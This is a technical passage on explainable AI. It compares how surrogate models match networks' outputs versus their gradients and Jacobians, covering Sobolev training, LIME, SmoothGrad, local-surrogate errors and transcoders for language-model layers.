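Chlenski and colleagues compared, on a larger scale, how well models agree on outputs and how well they agree on what those outputs depend on. They gave eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages from the BoolQ test, and recorded each model's log-odds of "true" against "false". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, 27,516 deletions in all, and recorded how much each deletion changed the log-odds. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they computed the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds, and between the effects of the deletions on each model.

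Median agreement was 0.718 on the predictions and 0.451 on the effects of deleting sentences, and agreement on predictions was higher in every pair. Deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the agreement on effects to 0.168.

Random variation between runs explains little of the gap, since it would still allow an agreement of at least 0.913 for any pair. However, some of the 0.451 doesn't depend on what the sentences say. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's effects among sentences that had the same role and position in the prompt and came from questions with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. Agreement after shuffling was still 0.175, mainly because deleting the question itself moves any model away from its answer. For sentences of the passage alone, agreement was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after.

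These results suggest that models' answers match more than their reasons do. But the gap nearly disappears among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses among those that both models also answer correctly.

| Questions | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on effects of deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
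| Correct answer is "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The agreement on predictions in the first row is high largely because the questions form two groups. Suppose two models' log-odds average 2 on questions whose answer is "true" and −2 on the others, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. If the groups are equally large and the two models' log-odds are unrelated within each group, the squared correlation over all questions is still 0.64. The grouping does not raise the agreement on deletion effects in this way, because each effect is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the group average cancels.

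The reversal in the last two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only questions that both models answer correctly leaves log-odds of a single sign, and a narrower range of values tends to lower a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues present these rows as a diagnostic alongside the main result. Together, the figures show that a high correlation between two models' predictions may reflect little more than that both usually answer correctly. The correlation is still a good guide for choosing a surrogate, because pairs that agree more on predictions generally also agree more on the effects of deletions (rank correlation 0.94).

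A surrogate can also be better on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o and sorted the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the sentence that most influenced Qwen's answer also most influenced GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time in the top third.

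This experiment is only indirect evidence about gradients. Deleting a sentence is a large change to the input, whereas a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and in the wave example which input matters depends on the size of the change. The surrogates are also language models with public weights, not simple functions that a person can read. They stand in for models whose weights are not public, and nobody trained them to copy those models. A surrogate trained to copy its target might agree with it more closely on both measures.

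### Training on derivatives

If matching the outputs is not enough, one can train the surrogate to match the derivatives as well. Czarnecki and colleagues called this Sobolev training, after the mathematical spaces in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values. With squared errors and first derivatives only, the loss is the average over the inputs of

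(f(x) − g(x))² + |∇f(x) − ∇g(x)|²

In the wave example, the first term averages 0.00005 and the second averages 50. With the two temperature sensors, if the network averages the readings and the surrogate is x1, the first term is zero on all the data but the second is 0.5. A surrogate that can use both inputs would therefore learn to average them.

But a readable surrogate may be too simple to match the gradients. A linear surrogate minimises the second term when its gradient equals the network's average gradient. For the wave that average is (1, 0), because the slopes in x2 cancel, so the best linear surrogate is still x1 and the second term is still 50. Training on derivatives only helps to choose among the functions that the surrogate can represent.

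Unlike a search over gradient directions, this loss also compares the lengths of the gradients, so it counts g as a poor match for f = ln(1 + g).

Matching the gradients of a function with several outputs requires its full Jacobian, which has one gradient per output and takes a lot of computation. Czarnecki and colleagues reduce the computation by combining the outputs with random weights at each training step and matching only the gradient of that combination.

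Czarnecki and colleagues tested the method on seven standard functions of two variables, training small ReLU networks on 20, 100 or 10,000 points. For six of the functions, matching the gradients as well as the outputs significantly reduced the error on new points, often by orders of magnitude, and it helped most when data were scarce. It made the fit worse for Ackley's function, which has small, steep bumps like those in the wave example, when there were too few points to capture the bumps. They also trained small networks to imitate larger ones that played three Atari games. Matching the gradients brought the small networks' choices of action closer to those of the larger networks, but only slightly in Pong, where most actions make no difference.

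These tests measured how well the outputs matched on new inputs. They show that derivatives are useful extra data, which makes sense because each gradient supplies one number per input variable. They are less direct evidence that the gradients also match on new inputs.

#### Noise as a substitute for gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that one can approximate Sobolev training without computing gradients by adding noise to the inputs. Let h be the difference between the two functions, and let ξ be random noise with standard deviation σ in each input. For small σ, h(x + ξ) is about h(x) + ξ · ∇h(x). Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

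average of h(x + ξ)² ≈ h(x)² + σ²|∇h(x)|²

The cross term disappears because the noise averages to zero. So matching the outputs on noisy inputs also matches the gradients, with a weight of σ².

Srinivas and Fleuret state that the remaining error is of order σ⁴, but in general it also includes σ²h(x) times the sum of the second derivatives of h. This term is zero where the outputs already match, or where both functions are linear, as ReLU networks are in small regions.

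Noise works well for the two sensors because it makes their readings, x1 and x2, differ. It works for the wave only if σ is well below 0.001. Larger noise moves the inputs across whole waves, and the average squared difference is then 0.00005 regardless of the slopes.

In their main experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, and then trained a four-layer network to imitate it from fewer images. To save computation, they matched only the gradient of the correct class's output. The table shows the four-layer network's accuracy on new images, in per cent.

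| Images per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 5.7 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 37.6 | 44.9 | 54.3 |
| Labels and outputs | 12.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| Labels, outputs and gradients | 13.8 | 33.4 | 39.6 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 54.6 |

Matching gradients added about six percentage points with five or ten images per class, but subtracted two with the full data set. A plausible reason is that the small network couldn't match both the outputs and the gradients, so when there were enough images to learn the outputs well, matching the gradients interfered with learning the outputs.

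In another experiment they matched only the directions of the gradients, using the same loss that Wetzel's search later minimised. They wanted to help one network learn to recognise scenes by having it imitate a different kind of network trained on ImageNet. Training could not reduce the gradient loss at all at the output layer, so they matched the gradients of the strongest activity in intermediate layers instead. In a test with ten images per class, training cut this loss by 26% at the earliest of these layers and by 1% at the latest. Including gradients in the loss therefore does not guarantee that they will match, so one has to measure how closely they do.

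#### Work since 2025

Derivative matching is used in chemistry, where the derivatives have a physical meaning. A force field is a model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the forces on the atoms are minus the gradient of that energy. A network that learns both energies and forces therefore learns a function and its gradient. In *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields*, Amin, Raja and Krishnapriyan (2025) trained small networks to match the second derivatives of a large network's energy as well. For N atoms, these form a table with 3N rows, but matching one random row at each training step worked about as well as matching more.

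The small networks were up to 20 times faster than the large one. They were also more accurate than small networks trained without the second derivatives, and in most cases more accurate than the large network on the kind of chemistry they specialised in. However, these surrogates are meant for speed and are no easier to interpret than other networks. The same kind of penalty can also be used to train transcoders, which are sparse layers that stand in for parts of a language model.

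*Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) proposes a check for models trained to match only outputs. It compares an image generator that works in 20 steps with a faster copy that needs four, giving both the same 100 prompts and the same random noise. It measures the difference between their outputs, relative to the size of the copy's output, and the corresponding relative difference between their derivatives with respect to the prompt, which both models receive as a list of numbers. If the two relative differences are similar, the copy has preserved the derivatives about as well as the outputs, but if the difference in derivatives is much larger, it has preserved them less well. For the wave and its surrogate x1, near x1 = 1, the relative difference is at most about 0.01 for the outputs and as high as 10 for the derivatives.

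## How closely does a local linear surrogate follow the gradient?

The gradient of a linear surrogate is its list of coefficients, which is the same everywhere. The obvious linear surrogate for a network near one input is the tangent at that input, whose coefficients are the network's partial derivatives there. The most popular methods instead work over a neighbourhood of some width, and their coefficients are at best an average of the gradients in it. This average can point in a different direction from the gradient at the input, and it also depends on the outer function φ.

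### LIME and SmoothGrad

LIME, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, first translates the input into features that a person can read, such as the presence or absence of each word in a text or each patch of an image. It then takes four steps:

1. Make many variations of the input by removing random words or patches.
2. Run the network on each variation.
3. Give each variation the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ, the bandwidth, sets how fast the weight falls off.
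4. Choose a small number of features and fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. For a classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues fit the linear model to the probability of a class, not the logit.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) start from gradients instead. In *SmoothGrad*, they average the gradient of the class score over many copies of an image, each with its own random noise. They do this because the raw gradient fluctuates. When they moved gradually from a photograph to a copy that looked identical, the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best heatmaps, and using more than 50 copies made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye, so their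 results show that averaging makes heatmaps easier to read, but not that it describes the network better. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient might be the ones the network uses.

The wave example, f = x1 + 0.01 sin(1000x2), has gradient (1, 10) at x2 = 0. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the second component by exp(−(1000σ)²/2), so the average is (1, 6.1) for σ = 0.001 and (1, 0.11) for σ = 0.003. With more noise it is almost (1, 0), the gradient of the surrogate x1. So σ determines whether the explanation describes the individual waves or the overall trend.

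### Why the fitted slope is an average gradient

LIME, which uses only a model's outputs, and SmoothGrad, which uses only its gradients, can give the same explanation when the noise is Gaussian. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves this for C-LIME, a simplified version of LIME that draws samples from a Gaussian centred on the input, weights them equally and keeps every feature.

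Let x be the input and ξ the noise, with standard deviation σ in each component. C-LIME chooses the slope w and the intercept b that minimise the average of (f(x + ξ) − b − w · ξ)². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = (average of ξ f(x + ξ)) / σ²

The Gaussian density p satisfies ∇p(ξ) = −(ξ/σ²) p(ξ), so integration by parts gives

w = −∫ f(x + ξ) ∇p(ξ) dξ = ∫ ∇f(x + ξ) p(ξ) dξ

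The last integral is the average gradient that SmoothGrad estimates. For g = x1² + 2x2², the gradient is linear in the inputs, so the noise cancels out of the average and the slope at (1, 1) is (2, 4) for any σ.

The theorem from Agarwal and colleagues requires Gaussian noise. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the average gradient of x³ around zero is 1, but the least-squares slope is 0.6. The function also has to be free of jumps, although they state the theorem for any function. If f is 1 where x1 is positive and 0 elsewhere, SmoothGrad returns zero because the gradient is zero wherever it exists, but the fitted slope at the jump is about 0.4/σ. This exception is useful for decision trees, because a local fit can give a direction even though the tree's gradient is zero. The theorem applies to ReLU networks because they have corners but no jumps.

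Agarwal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad and C-LIME on small networks that predicted bankruptcies and online purchases. The two methods gave nearly the same explanations with as few as 100 samples, and SmoothGrad's explanations stabilized with fewer samples than C-LIME's.

A wider neighbourhood makes the explanation steadier as the input changes. If the gradient of f is nowhere longer than M, moving the input a small distance changes the average gradient by at most about 0.8M/σ times that distance. (Agarwal and colleagues give 0.5 instead of 0.8, but f = |x1| exceeds their limit near zero.)

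#### Distance from the gradient at the input

If the gradient of f changes by at most β per unit of distance, the average gradient is within βσ√n of the gradient at the input, where n is the number of values in the input. The factor √n comes from the typical length of a noise vector, which is σ√n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so √n is about 388, and even slight noise in each pixel moves the image a long way.

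Without a limit like β, the gradient at a point does not constrain the network's behaviour elsewhere. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some pattern of outputs that the network's output at x alone does not. They prove that gradients are not informative for differentiable functions in general, even if the gradients have limited length or the function stays within a tiny distance of a linear one. This is because altering the function in a neighbourhood of x too small to contain any of the sampled inputs can change the gradient at x. The result extends to any finite number of explanations, so an average of fifty gradients is not informative either. Gradients become informative if there are limits on both their length and how fast they change.

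### What LIME's bins do to the slope

For tables of numbers, LIME usually divides each feature's range into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data. It then records only whether each sample falls into the same bin as the input being explained. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculate the resulting coefficients for a linear network f = a · x + b. With many samples, the coefficient of feature j approaches

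−aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

where αⱼ is the weighted share of samples in the input's bin, and θⱼ depends on the edges of the bin and the bandwidth. The formula has a simple meaning: it is aⱼ times the difference between the weighted average of xⱼ inside the bin and the weighted average outside it.

Garreau and von Luxburg describe the coefficients as proportional to the partial derivatives, but each feature has its own constant of proportionality, so the two vectors need not be parallel. For f = 10x1 − 10x2 they obtain coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, which is 25 degrees away from the gradient. The signs can also differ. If the input lies in the lowest bin, a feature that raises the output gets a negative coefficient, because the average inside the bin is below the average outside. The negative coefficient correctly describes the effect of being in that bin, but it misleads anyone who reads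 it as a slope.

The bandwidth can also reduce an important feature's coefficient to zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53 in the same example, the coefficient of x2 dropped to zero because the weighted averages inside and outside the bin had become equal. The partial derivative was still −10, and x1 kept its coefficient. If the bandwidth is very small, only samples in the input's own bins have any weight, so LIME has no other samples to compare them with and fits a constant. Gaudel et al. (2022) observed this in *s-LIME*, where LIME's coefficients for a random forest that classified wines were all zero at a bandwidth of 0.1.

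*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) analyses the standard implementation, which measures distance by counting the features that have left their bins. Here too the coefficients vanish at small bandwidths, and some change sign as the bandwidth varies. The paper recommends large bandwidths to avoid both problems. Shrinking the neighbourhood brings C-LIME's slope closer to the gradient, but it reduces binned LIME's coefficients to zero, so LIME works on tables only with fairly large neighbourhoods.

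The sampling causes a further shift. In Garreau and von Luxburg's setting, the samples come from a Gaussian centred on the average of the training data, and only the weights are centred on the input. Multiplying the Gaussian density by the Gaussian weights gives another Gaussian, centred between that average and the input. If the bandwidth equals the standard deviation of the data, the centre is halfway between them. Even a fit without bins would then return the average gradient around that midpoint.

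### The outer function at finite width

At a single input, an increasing φ changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. Over a neighbourhood, the slope of a linear fit to f = φ(g) is

w = average of φ′(g(x + ξ)) ∇g(x + ξ)

The factor φ′ is constant on each level set, but a neighbourhood contains parts of many level sets, and those where φ is steeper have more weight in the average. If g is linear, ∇g is the same vector everywhere and factors out of the average, so the direction stays the same. If g is curved, averaging generally changes the direction.

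Take the running example with φ(t) = exp(t/2), so that f = exp(x1²/2 + x2²), and let the noise have variance s. For a Gaussian variable y with mean m and variance s, the average of exp(ky²) is

(1 − 2ks)^(−1/2) · exp(km²/(1 − 2ks))

Differentiating with respect to m multiplies this by 2km/(1 − 2ks). For x1 the constant k is ½, and for x2 it is 1. At (1, 1) the slope of the fit is therefore proportional to

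(1/(1 − s), 2/(1 − 2s))

When the variance s is 0.2, the slope is (1.25, 3.33), which is 6 degrees away from (1, 2), the direction of the gradients of f and g at the centre. The angle is only half a degree at a variance of 0.02 but 17 degrees at 0.4. At 0.5 and above, the average is infinite because f grows too fast. A linear fit to g would have the direction (1, 2) at any width.

This can change which feature appears more important. At (2.2, 1), the gradient of g is (4.4, 4), so a fit to g ranks x1 first. With a variance of 0.2, a fit to f has a slope proportional to (2.75, 3.33), so it ranks x2 first.

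The same thing happens with probabilities and logits. For inputs far below zero, the sigmoid is almost exactly an exponential, so if the logit is g/2 − 20, the probability is very close to a constant times exp(g/2). The gradients of the logit and the probability point in the same direction at (2.2, 1), but a local surrogate fitted to the logit ranks x1 first there, while one fitted to the probability ranks x2 first.

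*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) gives an example with real data. It uses SHAP, a family of methods that credit each feature with its average effect when added to random sets of other features. The order of the most important features differed between explanations of log-odds and explanations of probabilities.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that when a network is confident and two redundant cues support its answer, a linear surrogate for the probability gives both cues small coefficients. Removing one cue might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper therefore fits the log-odds instead, a standard option in the SHAP software. According to the paper, this should work less well on inputs where the network is not confident, because removing all the features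 can push the probability close to zero, where the log-odds are hugely negative and pull the fit towards them. To limit this effect, the paper keeps probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.9999.

To find g, it is usually better to fit the surrogate to the logit than to the probability, because the sigmoid adds curvature unrelated to g. Fitting to probabilities is appropriate for estimating how much the probability itself will change. The logit may also be a curved function of g. Averaging unit gradients instead of full gradients would remove the effect of any increasing φ, because f and g have the same unit gradient at every sample.

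### Eight methods and their neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear surrogate to the network near an input. The methods differ in the noise they apply to the input and in whether they match the network's outputs or its gradients. Those that match gradients return the network's average gradient under any kind of noise, as a linear surrogate does in Sobolev training.

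| Method | How it varies the input | What it matches | Result for a linear network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | adds Gaussian noise | gradients | weights |
| Plain gradient | adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | gradients | weights |
| C-LIME | adds Gaussian noise | outputs | weights |
| Integrated Gradients | scales the whole input by factors from 0 to 1 | gradients | weights times inputs |
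| Gradient × Input | scales the whole input by factors close to 1 | gradients | weights times inputs |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion | sets some features to zero | outputs | weights times inputs |

For f = 2x1 + 4x2 at the input (3, 1), the first three methods return (2, 4) and the others return (6, 4). These vectors are 30 degrees apart and rank the features differently. Both are correct, because x2 has the larger effect per unit of change, but setting x1 to zero lowers the output more than setting x2 to zero. Only the first kind of answer is comparable with a gradient. Han and colleagues recommend it for continuous inputs because it recovers the network when the network is linear.

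They also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. If no linear function fits the network everywhere, any linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in another, with an error at least as large as the worst error of the best global linear fit. The proof builds a neighbourhood around an input where the explanation fails. An explanation is therefore incomplete without its neighbourhood. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly calls locality a modelling assumption about which changes to the input should count as nearby.

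The neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues trained networks to predict life expectancy and loan repayment, and explained 100 predictions of each. They then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, since altering unimportant features should barely change the output. The methods that did best in each test were those that vary the input in a similar way to the test. Methods that return weights times inputs did best when the researchers set the features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise.

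### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose a measure of how much a method changes the network it explains. The average gradient that SmoothGrad estimates is exactly the gradient of a smoothed network, f̃, whose output at x is the average of f over noisy copies of x. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat other methods as having such a surrogate too, and define the explanation gap as

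∫ |∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)|² dx

over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero, because its surrogate is the network itself.

Like the loss in Sobolev training, the gap depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions. If θ is the angle between them, then at each input

|∇f − ∇f̃|² = (|∇f| − |∇f̃|)² + |∇f| |∇f̃| (2 − 2 cos θ)

The last factor is the loss that Wetzel's search minimises. If f = ln(1 + g) and the surrogate is g, the squared difference between their gradients at (1, 1) is 11.25, although the gradients point in the same direction. The gradients (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) point in opposite directions but contribute only 0.0004 to the gap. The gap is suited to predicting the size of the network's response.

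Most methods never construct their surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measure a proxy for the gap. For each heatmap, they calculate the expected frequency (EF), which is higher for grainier heatmaps. The proxy, ΔEF, is the absolute difference between the EF of the raw gradient and that of the method's heatmap. They replace the gradient values with their ranks before computing EF, so the gradient's length has little effect on the proxy, although it does affect the gap.

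The table shows averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000, for two versions of an image network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. One version used ReLU units and the other used units with a rounded corner.

| Method | EF, ReLU | ΔEF, ReLU | EF, smoothed | ΔEF, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
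| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

The plain gradient of the smoothed network is less grainy than SmoothGrad's heatmap of the ReLU network, and it involves no surrogate. This is a good argument for training smooth networks when explanations matter. But the smoothed network is a different network, so its gradient does not help to explain a ReLU network that already exists. Smoothing may also reduce accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training both versions at 60% validation accuracy, and when they let training continue, the smoother networks ended up less accurate.

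The pattern is less clear in other architectures. SmoothGrad's ΔEF was 0.017 for ResNet-50 and only 0.001 for a vision transformer. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained vision transformers with ReLU units and with smoother GELU units, the ReLU version's gradients were slightly less grainy (0.239 against 0.248), contrary to their theory.

ΔEF is also a weak proxy for the gap, since it compares how grainy two heatmaps are, not what they highlight. Shifting a heatmap sideways leaves its EF unchanged, even if it then highlights the wrong object. Integrated Gradients has a very small ΔEF on the ReLU network, yet for a linear network it returns weights times inputs, which can be far from the gradient. A large ΔEF shows that a method has altered the gradient, but a small one is not evidence that the gap is small. For SmoothGrad, one could calculate both the gap and the cosine similarity directly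 from the two sets of gradients.

### Errors at the input being explained

A local surrogate can fit its neighbourhood well on average but fit poorly at the centre. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (November 2026), Burger tested this with a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. He chose 50 inputs that the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each, he drew 3,000 samples with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, fitted a logistic surrogate (a sigmoid of a linear function), and compared it with the network on 4,500 new samples. The skill score in the table is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to the error of a constant prediction, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the constant.

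| Distance from the input | Share of samples | Mean squared difference in probability | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| all samples | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogate's error close to the input was twice its overall error. At the input, its probability was off by 0.19 on average. This barely affects the overall score because so few samples fall near the input, and the problem gets worse in higher dimensions. With the same noise in ten dimensions, fewer than two samples in a billion would land within 0.3 of the input. All 50 inputs tested lay on a curved decision boundary, where a linear surrogate fits worst, so the errors elsewhere may be smaller.

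Sampling can also produce impossible inputs, where the network's behaviour may be irrelevant. Burger found that 73% of Gaussian samples based on five features from US census records broke a physical constraint, mostly by making capital gains or losses negative. Both are zero for most people, so independent noise makes at least one negative three times out of four. Preserving the correlations between features did not help.

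In a third experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on six census features. For each prediction, he fitted LIME's linear model separately to samples from six procedures, then compared each surrogate's outputs with the forest's on the 50 most similar real records. The reference procedure resampled complete records from the neighbourhood. Others shuffled some or all of the features independently, which breaks the relationships between them.

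| Sampling procedure | Mean squared difference in output | Most important feature differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.0064 | – |
| Reference, drawn again | 0.0064 | 8.0% |
| Numerical features shuffled | 0.0064 | 16.4% |
| Categorical features shuffled | 0.0066 | 17.6% |
| All features shuffled | 0.0066 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampling | 0.0172 | 90.0% |

Shuffling all the features changed the most important feature in a fifth of the explanations but hardly affected how well the outputs matched. Some of these changes are due to chance, since redrawing the reference sample changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Even so, checking a local surrogate's outputs would not have revealed which of these rankings to trust. LIME's own sampling did worse on both measures, but it differs from the other procedures in both the neighbourhood's width and how realistic the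 samples are, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

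## What does agreement of Jacobians show about sparse replacements for language-model layers?

A language model represents each token as a vector of a few thousand numbers and updates these vectors layer by layer. In most layers, a step called attention first moves information between tokens. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then computes an update for each token separately, and the model adds this update to the token's vector. Each hidden unit of the MLP, or neuron, multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the update.

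The obvious way to understand an MLP would be to read its neurons one at a time, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model that uses more concepts than it has neurons has to spread each concept over several neurons. For this reason Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the MLPs with transcoders. A transcoder is a much wider MLP that researchers train to give the original's output from the same input, while keeping almost all of its hidden units at zero for any one token. These hidden units are called features. In its simplest form the transcoder computes

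ŷ(x) = b + Σᵢ ReLU(eᵢ · x − tᵢ) dᵢ

The encoder eᵢ and the threshold tᵢ determine which inputs activate feature i, and the decoder dᵢ is the vector that the feature adds to the output.

Transcoders developed from sparse autoencoders, which have the same form but reconstruct their input to describe what it contains. A transcoder is supposed to describe how the layer computes its output. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model whose MLP outputs are sums of a few known vectors. On average, the transcoder's closest match to each known vector had a 52.6% higher cosine similarity than the sparse autoencoder's. That MLP already has the form of a transcoder, though, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary language models.

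Researchers usually test a transcoder by its outputs. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replace the MLP with the transcoder and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. They call this faithfulness, but it measures fidelity. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely the replacement's response to perturbations matches the original's. For very small perturbations, this amounts to comparing gradients.

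### From gradients to Jacobians

An MLP has as many gradients as outputs, and its Jacobian lists them as rows. In Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, the vectors have 2,560 entries, so an MLP's Jacobian has about 6.6 million. To compare two Jacobians A and B, researchers flatten each one into a single long list and take the cosine:

cos(A, B) = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries.

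An outer function can change this cosine. With one output, φ multiplies the gradient by a number, which cancels if it is positive. With several outputs, φ turns one list of numbers into another, and the chain rule gives

J_f(x) = J_φ(g(x)) · J_g(x)

The factor J_φ is now a matrix. Suppose g returns its two inputs unchanged and f returns (x1, 10x2). The Jacobian of g is the identity matrix, and that of f is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10. Their cosine is 11/(√2 × √101), or 0.774, even though each output of f has a gradient in the same direction as the matching output of g. If f returns (x2, x1) instead, the cosine is 0, even though f contains the same information as g. The cosine is guaranteed to stay at 1 only if J_φ multiplies every output by the same positive number.

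This strictness is mostly appropriate for a transcoder. Later layers use the MLP's output in fixed coordinates, so a rescaled or reshuffled copy would be a poor replacement. But an unwanted outer function can still distort the comparison. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, encountered this in Gemma 3, which normalises the MLP's output and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The transcoders they studied predict the result after this step. At many layers, fewer than ten neurons or features aligned with these factors dominated the cosine. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore divided the decoders by the factors and used the MLP's Jacobian from before the normalisation. This doesn't undo the normalisation, which removes any change along the output vector, so even a perfect transcoder could score below 1.

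Like the cosine between two gradients, the flattened cosine also counts directions in which real inputs never vary.

### How sparsity limits the cosine

An active feature has a slope of 1, so the transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of the outer products dᵢeᵢᵀ over the active features. Each term maps any change in the input to a multiple of dᵢ, so with k active features the Jacobian has a rank of at most k.

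This limits how high the cosine can be. Let A be the MLP's Jacobian, B any matrix of rank k or less, and P the orthogonal projection onto the space of outputs B can produce. Then A is the sum of PA and a remainder whose columns are orthogonal to that space. The remainder adds nothing to Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ, so the cosine is at most ‖PA‖/‖A‖.

How large PA can be depends on the singular values of A. For any matrix, one can find perpendicular input steps of length 1 that produce perpendicular changes in the output. The lengths of these changes are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and their squares add up to ‖A‖². A k-dimensional space captures most of A when it contains the k longest changes. Therefore

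cos(A, B) ≤ √((σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …))

and B = PA reaches this limit when the space is the best one.

If the singular values of a layer's Jacobian are 3, 2 and 1, the maximum cosine is 0.80 with one active feature and 0.96 with two. If the Jacobian of a Gemma 3 4B layer had 2,560 equal singular values, a transcoder with 47 active features could not achieve a cosine above √(47/2560), or 0.135. A low cosine may therefore result from sparsity rather than poor training, and one should compare it with the maximum as well as with 1. A skip transcoder avoids this limit by adding a linear function of the input to its output. This adds the same matrix, which can have any rank, to its Jacobian at every input.

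### A feature for one repeated input

In a case where the right answer is known, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can match a layer's outputs but not its Jacobian. The layer takes the absolute value of each input, which requires two ReLU units per input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data finds almost exactly these units.

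Olah then replaced some of the training data with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). With only 5% of the data repeated in this way, the transcoder learned an additional feature:

p · ReLU(λp · x − b)

This feature responds to p and outputs p. The original layer has nothing like it. The feature forms because training penalises active features, and the correct solution needs three of them at p, while this one can produce the output by itself. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether such features formed.

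Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2, and no other feature is active near p. At p the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder's output is correct. If x1 falls to 0.9, the first three entries of the output should be (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). For these three inputs and outputs, the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix, while all nine entries of the transcoder's Jacobian are 1. The cosine between them is 3/(√3 × 3), or 0.577. The transcoder's off-diagonal entries wrongly imply that the layer's first output depends on the second and third inputs.

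One reason to compare Jacobians instead of weights is that different weights can compute the same function. Reordering a layer's neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the layer's output or Jacobian. However, the Jacobian at a single input does not determine the features. In two dimensions, features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can give the same Jacobian, the identity matrix, as features along (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). To tell such sets apart, one has to look at how the Jacobian changes between inputs as features switch on and off.

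### Training the Jacobians to match

Olah's remedy is to add a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

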